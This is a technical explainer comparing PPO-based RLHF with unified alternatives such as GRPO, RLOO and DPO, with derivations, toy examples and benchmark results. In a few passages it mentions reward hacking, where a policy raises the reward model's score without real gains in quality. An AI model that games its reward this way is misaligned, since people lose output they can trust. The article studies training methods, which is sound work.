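# Alternatives to PPO in RLHF that put reward and stability in one objective

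## How PPO-based RLHF works and where its two restraints sit

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Pretraining fits these probabilities to text from the internet, and RLHF then shifts them towards responses that people prefer. In reinforcement learning, the model is called a policy and written π(y|x), the probability of response y given prompt x.

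The usual algorithm for that shift has been proximal policy optimisation (PPO). *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced it and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), it became the dominant choice in early large-scale RLHF systems. RLHF with PPO restrains the model in two separate places. A penalty discourages it from leaving its starting point, and a clip limits how much it can gain by changing on any one batch of data. Several families of newer methods put the reward and the restraint into a single loss, and most of them begin from an equation that the PPO procedure already implies.

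### From demonstrations to a reward model

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, set the pattern for PPO-based RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes its three training stages. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate good answers that contractors wrote for about 13,000 prompts. A frozen copy of the resulting model later serves as the reference policy, π_ref.

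The next stage turns comparisons into a score. People often find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, so the contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, over about 33,000 prompts. A reward model then learns to reproduce the rankings. It is itself a language model, with its output layer swapped for one that produces a single number, r(x, y). The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

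P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

Here y_w is the response the labeller preferred, y_l is the other, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training minimises −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ), averaged over all pairs. Widening the gap in favour of the preferred response lowers the loss, but by less and less as the gap grows.

In a simple example, a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference policy gives them with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2, so the highest-scoring response is also the least likely. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these scores mean that a labeller prefers C to A 88% of the time and B to A 73% of the time. A label that favours C over A adds 0.13 to the reward model's loss, while the opposite label adds 2.13.

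The formula depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to all three scores changes nothing. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to set the zero point themselves, which they did by shifting the scores until the contractors' demonstrations averaged 0. The scores are also estimates from noisy data. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, and in a cross-validation test, reward models predicted the choices of labellers outside their training groups 69.6% of the time. Pushing a policy towards high scores therefore also pushes it towards the errors in them.

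### The objective, with its penalty on distance from the start

In the last stage the policy answers new prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT, with no human labels), the reward model scores the answers, and training raises the probability of the ones that scored well. The quantity to maximise is

E[ r(x, y) ] − β KL(π || π_ref)

where the average runs over prompts and over responses that the policy itself samples. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another:

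KL(π || π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise, and the coefficient β sets the price of distance.

Without the penalty, the best policy would be to answer C every time, which is good only if the scores are right. Most of InstructGPT's comparison data came from supervised policies, and a reward model's scores for text unlike its training data may be very unreliable. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the penalty to GPT-2, partly to keep the policy within the range where the reward model is valid. The penalty also acts as an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping its answers varied. In the paper's story-continuation tasks, the labellers judged only style, so the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. *Learning to summarize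 from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gave the same two reasons for using the penalty in its models that summarised Reddit posts.

How much the penalty matters in practice seems to depend on what else restrains the policy. In *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization*, Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023) trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model with PPO using low-rank adaptation, which tunes only about 0.2% as many parameters as the model has. Removing the penalty did no harm. With language models as judges, the win rate against an older OpenAI model was 48.2% without the penalty and 46.7% or 47.5% with it, depending on how they computed the penalty. They suggest that leaving most of the parameters untouched is itself a restraint, but this is still a hypothesis because they lacked the hardware to try full fine-tuning.

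### PPO's loss and its clip

Maximising the objective takes many rounds. In each round, the current policy π_t produces a batch of responses, and PPO takes several gradient steps on that batch before sampling again. Reusing the batch reduces the amount of sampling needed, but after the first step the updated policy π_θ differs from π_t, which produced the data. Schulman and colleagues found that taking repeated steps on the same batch without restraint often changed the policy so much that training failed.

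The loss needs two quantities. The advantage, Â, is a response's reward minus the average reward expected for that prompt, so it is positive for responses that do better than usual. The ratio ρ = π_θ / π_t records how far a probability has moved since sampling. PPO maximises

E[ min( ρ Â, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Â ) ]

where the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε by the nearer limit. A value of 0.2 for ε did best in the original experiments.

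In the first round of the toy case, π_t still equals π_ref. The average reward is 0.5, so the advantages of A, B and C are −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. Raising C from 0.1 to 0.12 brings its ratio to 1.2, and beyond that point its term in the loss stays flat. Lowering A likewise brings no further gain once A falls from 0.6 to 0.48. But the minimum in the formula makes the clip one-sided. If a step mistakenly raises A to 0.78, the ratio of 1.3 stays unclipped in the loss, and the next step pushes A back down.

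Clipping removes the incentive for a large change but does not prevent one. All responses share the same parameters, so a step that helps B may push C past 0.12. Language models allow even larger changes because implementations compute the ratio separately for each token. If each of the 24 tokens in a short response becomes 20% more likely, the whole response becomes about 80 times more likely before clipping takes effect.

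Schulman and colleagues tested the clip on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The average score was 0.82 with the clip and −0.39 with no restraint. The latter was negative because training on one task ended up worse than random behaviour. A KL penalty in place of the clip reached 0.74 at best. This penalty ties π_θ to π_t, the policy of a moment ago, and differs from the RLHF penalty, which ties π_θ to π_ref. The networks had two hidden layers of 64 units each, so these results are a poor guide to the size of the effect in a language model.

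### The four models

PPO-based RLHF uses four models. The policy is the model that will eventually serve users. The reference policy is a frozen copy of the starting model and supplies the probabilities for the KL penalty. The reward model, also frozen, scores finished responses. The value model predicts the reward from the prompt and the text so far, and PPO needs this prediction to compute the advantage.

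The value model is trained alongside the policy and has caused problems of its own. Stiennon and colleagues gave it separate parameters because, in a shared network, its updates could partly destroy the pretrained policy early in training. Ouyang and colleagues used 6-billion-parameter reward models even for their 175-billion-parameter policy, in part because training a reward model at the larger size could be unstable, which made the result a poor starting point for a value model. GRPO and RLOO, two later relatives of PPO, have no value model and instead compare several responses to the same prompt.

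Storing all this, along with gradients and optimiser states for the models in training, takes a lot of memory. According to Sun and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter model requires eight 80-gigabyte A100 processors with a standard open-source library. The procedure did work, though. Contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger.

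### Two restraints in two places

The KL penalty is part of the reward. Implementations subtract β log(π/π_ref) at every token, add the reward model's score at the last token, and compute the advantage from the result. The clip is part of the loss that PPO uses to turn advantages into parameter changes. The penalty compares the policy with a fixed reference model, while the clip compares it with a model that PPO replaces after every batch.

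For this reason, the clip does not limit how far the policy can move in total. If it held C's growth to exactly 20% a round and there were no KL penalty, C's probability would still rise from 0.1 to 1 in 13 rounds. Ziegler and colleagues trained on 2 million sampled responses in batches of 512 or 1,024, or roughly 2,000 to 4,000 rounds. Sun and colleagues point out that a clipped policy can still drift into reward hacking after enough rounds.

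The penalty changes which policy training moves toward, but it doesn't limit the size of each step. A few large steps on one unlucky batch can damage the policy before the penalty has pulled it back. Fixing β also doesn't guarantee a particular KL divergence. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended up at quite different divergences, and in some experiments they adjusted β during training, by at most 2% at a time, to hold the divergence near a target.

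*Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2026) formulates PPO-based RLHF with two restraints. A penalty inside the objective discourages the policy from moving away from the starting model, and a constraint outside the objective keeps each update close to the current policy. The paper argues that the two increasingly conflict as training proceeds.

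### The exact optimum

The penalised objective has an exact solution, and a few lines of algebra are enough to find it. For a single prompt the objective is

J(π) = Σ_y π(y|x) ( r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) )

Because r equals β log exp(r/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ_y π(y|x) log( π(y|x) / ( π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) ) )

The inner denominator is almost a probability distribution, except that it does not add up to one. Dividing it by its own sum, the partition function Z(x), repairs that:

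π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

Substituting π* back in leaves

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π || π*)

Z(x) does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when its two distributions match. The objective is therefore maximized at π = π*, where it equals β log Z(x).

The ideal policy is the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by exp(r/β), then divided by Z so that the probabilities sum to 1. In the toy case, Z is 2.154 at β = 1 and 8.277 at β = 0.5.

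| Response | π_ref | Reward | π_ref × exp(r), β = 1 | π* at β = 1 | π* at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.600 | 0.279 | 0.072 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.379 | 0.268 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 | 0.739 | 0.343 | 0.660 |

At β = 1 the most likely response is still B, because C's probability under the reference is too low. The average reward rises from 0.5 under the reference to 1.06, at a KL divergence of 0.30. Halving β raises the average reward to 1.59 and more than triples the divergence, to 1.06. A response with zero probability under the reference keeps zero probability at any β, because its new probability is a multiple of the old one.

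At the optimum, every response has the same reward after the penalty. This common value is β log Z, which is 0.77 for A, B and C when β = 1. The penalty lowers B's reward from 1 and C's from 2, and it raises A's from 0 because the policy now gives A less often than the reference did. No response has an advantage over any other, so shifting probability between them would not improve the objective.

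With three responses, Z is quick to compute. But GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 10^113 different continuations of 24 tokens, the length Ziegler and colleagues used for their style tasks, and that is too many to sum. PPO avoids computing Z by using samples to move the policy towards π*. The newer methods differ largely in whether they cancel Z, estimate it or drop it.

### Forward and reverse KL

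The KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments. For a policy that always answers C, KL(π || π_ref) = log(1/0.1) = 2.30, which is large but finite. KL(π_ref || π) is infinite, because the policy never gives A or B and the reference often does. The RLHF objective uses the first order, so the penalty is bounded when a policy stops giving some responses but infinite when it gives a response that the reference never would.

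When a model is fitted to a fixed target distribution, KL(target || model) is usually called forward KL and KL(model || target) reverse KL. RLHF's penalty is a reverse KL with π_ref as the target. By the last equation of the derivation, maximising the whole objective also minimises a reverse KL, with π* as the target. Usage varies, and He and colleagues call penalties of the form KL(π_θ || π_0) forward, where π_0 is the starting model.

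Minimising the KL divergence in either direction leads to π* if the policy can match it exactly, but the results differ if it cannot. Suppose a limited model has to give A and C equal probability, and the target is π* at β = 0.5, with probabilities 0.072, 0.268 and 0.660. Minimising the forward KL yields 0.366, 0.268 and 0.366, which keeps the right total for A and C together but makes A five times as likely as it should be. Minimising the reverse KL yields 0.310, 0.380 and 0.310. This puts less probability on the pair because the reverse KL heavily penalises giving probability to A, which is very unlikely under the target.

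The forward direction is useful in practice because minimising KL(π* || π_θ) is the same as maximising Σ_y π*(y|x) log π_θ(y|x), which is ordinary supervised fine-tuning with a weight on each response. In the toy case, one could sample from the reference, weight every A by 1, every B by 2.72 and every C by 7.39, and reach the β = 1 optimum without a value model or clipping.

### Unified objectives, and how to judge them

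The RLHF objective combines a reward and a penalty in one formula. PPO handles the control on each update outside that formula, along with the value model that makes the updates workable. A unified objective is a single loss that includes both the reward signal and the restraint on how far the policy moves, so plain gradient descent can increase reward and limit that movement. The restraint may be relative to the starting model, the current policy or both. If it is relative only to the starting model, stability has to come from somewhere else, such as a fixed dataset or small learning rates.

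One standard for comparing such methods with PPO is reward exploitation, which means raising the reward model's score without raising real quality. Papers also call this reward hacking or over-optimisation. Detecting it requires a separate judgement of quality, from people or another model. A fair comparison also requires policies that have moved equally far from the reference, since a lower β allows a higher score under any method.

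Update stability means that training does not collapse, swing or depend heavily on the random seed. A severe failure occurred in the robotics task, where unrestrained updates left the policy performing worse than random behaviour. A mild one occurred when runs with different seeds drifted to different KL divergences under the same β.

Implementing PPO requires keeping four models in memory, generating new responses every round of training, and tuning at least β, ε, the number of passes over each batch, and the value model's settings.

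## The case for keeping the two restraints separate

Much of PPO's complexity serves a purpose that simpler methods have to meet in some other way. PPO samples new responses in every round, so training corrects the policy's current behaviour. Researchers have mostly tested the value of this by comparing PPO with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on a fixed set of labelled pairs, without a separate reward model or sampling. They have also found that PPO can work without its value model, and sometimes without one of its restraints.

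### What fresh samples add

Suppose labellers in the toy case had compared only A with B, so the data contained nothing about C. A policy that samples its own responses would still write C one time in ten, and the reward model would score it based on what it had learned about good answers from other prompts. That score may be wrong, which is one reason for the KL penalty. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) gives this wider search over responses as part of the reason reinforcement learning with a reward model tends to beat training on demonstrations alone.

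Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) show in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* that DPO can favour a response the reference policy never gives. In their example, the reference policy gives two responses a probability of 0.5 each and a third a probability of zero. The dataset holds one comparison, in which the first response beats the second. DPO's loss is then log(1 + (b/a)^β), where a and b are the new probabilities of the first and second responses. Any policy with b = 0 minimises this loss, including one that gives the third response 90% of the time. PPO cannot produce that policy because its KL penalty keeps the third response's probability at zero.

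Real language models give every response some probability, so the penalty never rules any response out completely, and the size of the effect has to be measured. In a simulation by Xu and colleagues with eight prompts and eight responses, DPO raised the probability of one response from 0.11 to 0.23, even though that response was missing from the data. The reward model made similar mistakes about missing responses, but the KL penalty limited their effect on the policy trained with PPO.

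Sampling also lets PPO train on prompts that nobody has labelled. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) took prompts from the training set of GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems, and scored the policy's answers with 70-billion-parameter reward models. Accuracy rose from 46% to as much as 62%. A 13-billion-parameter reward model did worse on prompts unlike those in its training data, so the benefit depends on how well the reward model generalises.

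PPO also discourages bad responses more directly. It multiplies each response's contribution by its advantage, so a below-average response gets a negative weight and training pushes its probability down. In the fine-tuning example above, the weights (1, 2.72 and 7.39) are all positive, and A becomes less likely only because B and C have larger weights.

*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence that this matters. The researchers compared RLOO, a relative of PPO that learns from every sampled response, with RAFT, which fine-tunes on the best response in each group and discards the rest. GPT-4 judged the results on three pairings of model and dataset. With two samples per prompt, RLOO won 61.3% of comparisons on average and RAFT won 56.1%. With four samples, RLOO won 61.9% and RAFT 59.5%, so RLOO did better with two samples than RAFT did with four. Adding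 heavy noise to the rewards also hurt RAFT more, since it keeps only one response per group and a ranking error can make it keep the wrong one.

### RLOO and GRPO: a baseline without a value model

In RLOO and GRPO, the rewards of several responses to the same prompt take the place of the value model's prediction.

RLOO stands for REINFORCE leave-one-out. REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method from 1992, changes the log-probability of each sampled response in proportion to its reward minus a baseline. For k responses, RLOO sets the advantage of response i to

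A_i = R_i − (1/(k − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} R_j

where R_i is the reward after the KL penalty, r(x, y_i) − β log( π_θ(y_i|x) / π_ref(y_i|x) ). The baseline is the average reward of the other responses. Because it does not depend on response i, it reduces the noise in the gradient without changing its average.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a language model for mathematics. It samples a group of G responses and computes

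Â_i = ( r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G) ) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. Every token in response i receives this advantage, and PPO's clipped loss does the rest.

In the first round of the toy case, four samples might be A, A, B and C. The policy still equals the reference, so the penalty is zero and R_i equals r_i.

| Response | Reward | Average of the other three | RLOO advantage | GRPO advantage |
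|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −0.90 |
| A | 0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −0.90 |
| B | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| C | 2 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 1.51 |

The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.83. The two methods' advantages differ here only by a constant factor, but only RLOO's depend on the scale of the rewards. If the rewards were 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.2, RLOO's advantages would shrink tenfold while GRPO's would stay the same. GRPO therefore gives a prompt with four nearly equal answers as much influence as one with clear differences, even if the small differences are mostly reward-model error. Dividing by a standard deviation ten times smaller also has roughly the same effect as making β ten times smaller for that prompt.

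*DeepSeekMath* gives two reasons for dropping the value model. The value model is typically about as large as the policy, and the reward model usually scores only the end of a response, which makes it hard to learn an accurate value for every earlier token. Ahmadian and colleagues found that PPO earned more reward the less it relied on the value model's predictions for unfinished responses. They attribute this to pretraining, which concentrates the model's probability on a few sensible tokens and so makes its gradients less noisy than those of a policy that starts from random behaviour.

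GRPO saves memory, but Lambert (2025), in the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that practitioners often run it with far more samples per prompt than PPO. The DeepSeekMath team drew 64 for each question. GRPO also still needs a reward model unless a program can check the answers. The original algorithm takes one as input, although *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* describes GRPO as working without a learned reward model.

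### Changing one restraint at a time

Neither GRPO nor RLOO merges PPO's two restraints, the KL penalty and the clip. GRPO moves the KL penalty out of the reward and into the loss, so both restraints appear in one formula, but they remain separate terms with their own settings and refer to different policies. RLOO keeps the penalty inside the reward and has no clip. Its formula assumes that the responses come from the policy it is updating, so it relies on new samples, whereas PPO makes repeated passes over old ones.

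Keeping the restraints separate lets researchers test each one. Ahmadian and colleagues found that the clip affected less than 5% of the loss on average in their PPO runs. Switching it off made no meaningful difference, and removing the ratio ρ as well gave a slight improvement. The DeepSeekMath team made only one update per batch, so ρ equals 1 for every token and the clip has no effect.

Other researchers have loosened or removed the restraint that keeps the policy near its starting point. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains models to use tools on maths problems, keeps the clip but omits the KL term. A rule checks the answers, so there is no reward model for the policy to exploit, and the result may not carry over to training on preferences. Xu and colleagues let the reference policy slowly follow the current one. With a 34-billion-parameter model, this raised the share of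 competition-level programming problems solved within five attempts from 7.5% to 9.1%, but it barely changed the score on a dialogue task. They suggest that a fixed reference can hold the policy too close to its starting point on hard tasks. That explanation also fits the claim by He and colleagues that the two restraints increasingly conflict, so it only partly supports keeping them separate.

Moving a restraint can introduce errors, too. For each sampled token, GRPO estimates the KL divergence as u − log u − 1, where u = π_ref/π_θ. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, point out that GRPO omits the factor ρ, which the estimate needs because the tokens come from π_t. The omission matters even for fresh samples, where ρ equals 1, because the derivative of ρ is not zero. Without that derivative, the gradient of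 the estimate is (1 − u) ∇log π_θ. Averaged over the policy's own tokens, this is the gradient of KL(π_ref || π_θ), whereas the RLHF objective penalizes KL(π_θ || π_ref). PPO avoids this problem by keeping the penalty in the reward.

### The 2024 comparisons with DPO

By early 2024, DPO had produced many of the best results on academic benchmarks, and Xu and colleagues tested whether PPO had been evaluated fairly. They trained models with both methods on human preferences about dialogue and safety, and on programming problems where the reward was 10 for passing every test and 0 otherwise. They also tried an iterative form of DPO, which labels new responses from the policy and trains on those.

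| Task and measure | Fine-tuned model | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue: score from a separate reward model | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| Safety data: safe responses | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Safety data: helpfulness relative to a published model | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | +1.69 |
| APPS, introductory problems solved | 38.6% | not tested | 34.2% | 44.4% |
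| CodeContests, problems solved | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

The dialogue and safety results come from Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and the programming results from Code Llama with 34 billion. In GPT-4's direct comparisons of dialogue responses, PPO won 42%, DPO won 30%, and the rest were ties. DPO's safety rate was 55.4% at first and rose to 95.8% after the researchers did extra fine-tuning on safe responses and removed pairs in which both responses were safe or both were unsafe. PPO reached 99.5% without either step.

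The gaps are widest in programming, where tests give an almost perfect reward and no reward model has to capture human preferences. PPO's advantage there also depended on model size. A 7-billion-parameter model solved 29.4% of the introductory problems after PPO training, slightly fewer than the 30.0% it solved before.

PPO needed careful settings as well. With a batch size of 64 and none of the improvements the researchers recommend, the 34-billion-parameter model fell from 38.6% to 18.0% on the introductory problems. Normalising the advantages brought it back to 38.1%, larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and a slowly updated reference model added the last 2.1 points. A team that stopped at the first result would have concluded that PPO makes the model worse. On dialogue, the same changes raised the score only from 0.706 to 0.718.

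Ivison and colleagues ran a broader and more closely matched comparison. They started from Tülu 2, an open 13-billion-parameter model, and trained it with each method on five preference datasets. Both methods used the same labelled pairs, at most 60,908 from each dataset, and the PPO reward models were trained on no other preference data. On eleven benchmarks grouped into six skills, PPO scored higher with all five datasets, by an average of 0.7 points, a small but statistically significant difference.

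PPO scored 2.9 points higher than DPO on coding and 1.3 higher on reasoning, but 2.5 lower on truthfulness. It also scored 2.3 higher on safety, almost entirely because of one dataset, Chatbot Arena 2023, where PPO scored 79.4 and DPO 67.3. On the other four datasets, PPO's safety score was slightly lower on average. The choice of data mattered far more than the algorithm, with DPO's overall score ranging from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets.

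A better reward model helped PPO much less than it helped best-of-16 selection. Picking the best of 16 responses with a 70-billion-parameter reward model improved the starting model by 10.3 points, compared with 5.8 for a 13-billion-parameter one. Replacing the smaller reward model with the larger one in PPO raised the final average only from 62.2 to 62.8. This weakens the argument that a separate reward model lets PPO benefit from every improvement in reward modelling.

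Ahmadian and colleagues reached a different ranking. On Anthropic's dialogue data with Llama 7B, RLOO with four samples won 64.1% of comparisons against the dataset's preferred responses, DPO won 61.9%, and PPO won 32.0%. PPO's answers averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 104.4 for DPO's, which suggests that the PPO run had gone wrong. Xu and colleagues found PPO ahead on data from the same source. The disagreement probably reflects tuning more than what PPO can do, but a method that skilled teams find hard to tune has a real disadvantage.

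### Later results and use in released models

In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on about 7,500 real user requests, using a reward model trained on human preferences. GRPO performed best overall, ahead of PPO and on-policy DPO, which uses fresh samples from the model. When the models answered without writing out their reasoning first, GRPO raised the fine-tuned Llama model's average on three chat benchmarks from 7.1 to 32.1, and Qwen's from 12.0 to 31.0. Training without a value model, as GRPO does, therefore seems compatible with large gains on preferences as well as on maths.

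Developers of released models have used several approaches. Xu and colleagues say ChatGPT and Claude were trained with PPO as of 2023, while Ivison and colleagues list Tülu 2, Zephyr and Mixtral-Instruct as trained with DPO. According to Bhaskar and colleagues, the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 was trained with rejection sampling, which keeps only the best sampled responses, and repeated rounds of preference optimisation. Much of GRPO's use is on maths and code, where a program can check the answer. Its popularity there is weak evidence of how well it works for preference training, and Bhaskar and colleagues found that models trained only on checkable problems did poorly at general chat.

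### Why on-policy training might do better

*Beyond RLHF* (2025) proposes a theoretical explanation for the common finding that RLHF outperforms DPO. It starts from an ideal policy, here written π_ideal, and assumes that people's choices reveal its probabilities:

P(a preferred to b) = π_ideal(a|x)^γ / ( π_ideal(a|x)^γ + π_ideal(b|x)^γ )

This is the Bradley-Terry model with γ log π_ideal as the reward. A higher γ makes people choose the more probable response more consistently.

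The theory also assumes that π_ideal belongs to a finite set Π of candidate policies and that the rewards implied by these policies are bounded. Reward models belong to another set, M, and every policy implied by a reward model in M is also in Π. The argument works best if M is much smaller than Π, which is plausible if judging an answer is easier than writing one. The labelled responses must also cover what π_ideal would write. A coverage coefficient C limits how much larger the squared error in reward can be on the ideal policy's responses than on the labelled ones.

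With n labelled pairs, and leaving out constants and the allowed probability of failure, the bounds on KL(π_ideal || π_θ) after training are

likelihood of the labelled pairs: C_Π log|Π| / (γ² n)

reward model and on-policy training: log|Π| / n + C_M log|M| / (γ² n)

where |Π| and |M| are the sizes of the sets. The likelihood method, a close relative of DPO, has to identify the whole policy from responses that another model wrote, so poor coverage multiplies the size of the larger set. On-policy training uses those responses only to fit the reward model and then trains the policy on its own responses. If log|Π| is 100, log|M| is 10, both coverage coefficients are 20 and γ is 1, the bounds are 2,000/n and 300/n.

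These are upper bounds on the error, and a smaller bound does not guarantee a smaller error. The advantage also disappears if the reward models are as hard to learn as the policies. The proofs leave out the penalty for moving away from π_ref, and the on-policy objective adds an entropy bonus. *Beyond RLHF* presents the bonus as a correction to standard RLHF, whose policy stays tied to the reference if β is fixed and collapses onto a single response per prompt if β falls to zero.

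The experiments support only part of the explanation. On Reddit summaries with a 6.9-billion-parameter model, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to the human-written summary 55.6% of the time and the likelihood method's output 59.0% of the time. The rate was 82.0% for standard RLHF and 84.0% for the corrected version. But preference distillation, which trains the policy to match the reward model's predicted preferences without reinforcement learning, reached 83.9%. Its basic bound is the same as the likelihood method's, although the bound can be better when the training responses come from a well-aligned model. In this test, most of the gap seems to come from using a reward model, and little of it from reinforcement learning.

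## Direct preference losses: the reward model absorbed into the policy

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the language model as its own reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that a policy's probabilities, compared with those of the reference model, already define a reward, so one supervised loss on labelled pairs can replace both the separate reward model and PPO. An earlier method, SLiC-HF, also trained directly on preferences, but according to Lambert it was never widely adopted.

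### From the optimum to the loss

The derivation begins with the exact optimum of the penalised objective, π* = π_ref exp(r/β) / Z(x), which gives the best policy for a known reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward for which a known policy is best:

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

In the toy case at β = 1, C's probability rises from 0.1 to 0.343. The logarithm of 0.343/0.1 is 1.23, and adding log Z = 0.77 recovers C's reward of 2.

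For a language model Z(x) is still too large a sum to compute. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and β log Z(x) is the same in both, so it cancels. Putting the difference into the reward model's loss, with the trainable policy π_θ in place of π*, gives the DPO loss for one pair:

L_DPO = −log σ( β log( π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) )

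The response's implicit reward, written r̂, is β log(π_θ/π_ref), and the difference inside σ is the margin. Training the policy on this loss is the same as fitting a reward model whose output is r̂.

Writing the reward as β log(π/π_ref) does not limit the predicted choices or best policies it can represent. Adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt changes neither, so rewards that differ only in this way are interchangeable. Rafailov and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that each set of interchangeable rewards has exactly one member of this form, the one for which Z(x) equals 1. In the toy case, this reward's values are −0.77, 0.23 and 1.23.

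### One labelled pair

The gradient of the loss is

∇L_DPO = −β σ( r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w) ) ( ∇log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l|x) )

A gradient descent step raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The σ factor gives a pair more weight the more the current implicit rewards favor the rejected response. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weight.

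Suppose the dataset holds one label, C preferred to A, and β is 1. The table shows the policy, which starts equal to the reference, before and after one gradient step. For simplicity, the step has a learning rate of 1 and acts directly on the three log-probabilities before normalisation. It raises C's by 0.5 and lowers A's by 0.5.

| Policy | A | B | C | Margin | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
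| Reference | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| After one step | 0.439 | 0.362 | 0.199 | 1 | 0.313 | 0.27 |
| π* at β = 1 | 0.279 | 0.379 | 0.343 | 2 | 0.127 | 0.12 |
| A policy that mostly answers B | 0.028 | 0.938 | 0.034 | 2 | 0.127 | 0.12 |

Training continues past π* because the weight there is still positive. If the dataset held many labels for this pair in the true proportions, training would stop at π*, because the 88% of labels favouring C, each with a weight of 0.12, would cancel the 12% favouring A, each with a weight of 0.88. With only a single label favouring C, nothing cancels its effect, so the loss keeps falling until A has almost no probability compared with C, whatever the value of β.

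### What the loss restrains

DPO is a unified objective because its loss includes both β and the reference policy. Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) also call it that in *WPO*. A lower β lets the policy move further from the reference, since a margin of 2 requires the log-ratios of C and A to differ by 2 at β = 1 and by 4 at β = 0.5.

DPO is meant to limit the policy's KL divergence from the reference model, but it never measures that divergence. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) point out in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that the constraint holds only at the optimum and is not enforced during training. The loss also does not refer to the current policy π_t, so the size of each update depends on the learning rate and the gradient weight. Without an explicit reward, DPO also has no score for responses outside the preference data.

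DPO can therefore drift towards a response outside the data, as in the example by Xu and colleagues. In the last row of the table, a policy that answers B 94% of the time has the same ratio of C to A as π*, and so the same loss, although its KL divergence from the reference is 0.95, compared with 0.30 for π*. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) argues that direct losses in general have this problem, because they control the ratio within a pair but not each response's own distance from the reference. Raheja and Pochhi describe one fix, HyPO, which keeps the DPO loss on the fixed data and adds a KL penalty computed on fresh samples.

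### The case for DPO

DPO training uses no reward model, value model or sampling, so it is close to ordinary fine-tuning. Rafailov and colleagues argue that it also removes a cause of PPO's instability. In their analysis, β log Z(x) acts as a baseline for the rewards. Leaving it out makes PPO's gradients noisy, and learning it with a value model is hard. DPO avoids both problems because the term cancels exactly in its loss.

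In the cleanest experiment in "Direct Preference Optimization", GPT-2-large was trained to continue film reviews with positive sentiment. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, so methods could be compared at equal KL divergence. Across 22 training runs, DPO reached the highest reward at every divergence, even against a version of PPO that trained on the true reward. On Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time and PPO's 57%. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of comparisons. On news articles, which neither method had trained on, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones 36% of the time and PPO's 26%.

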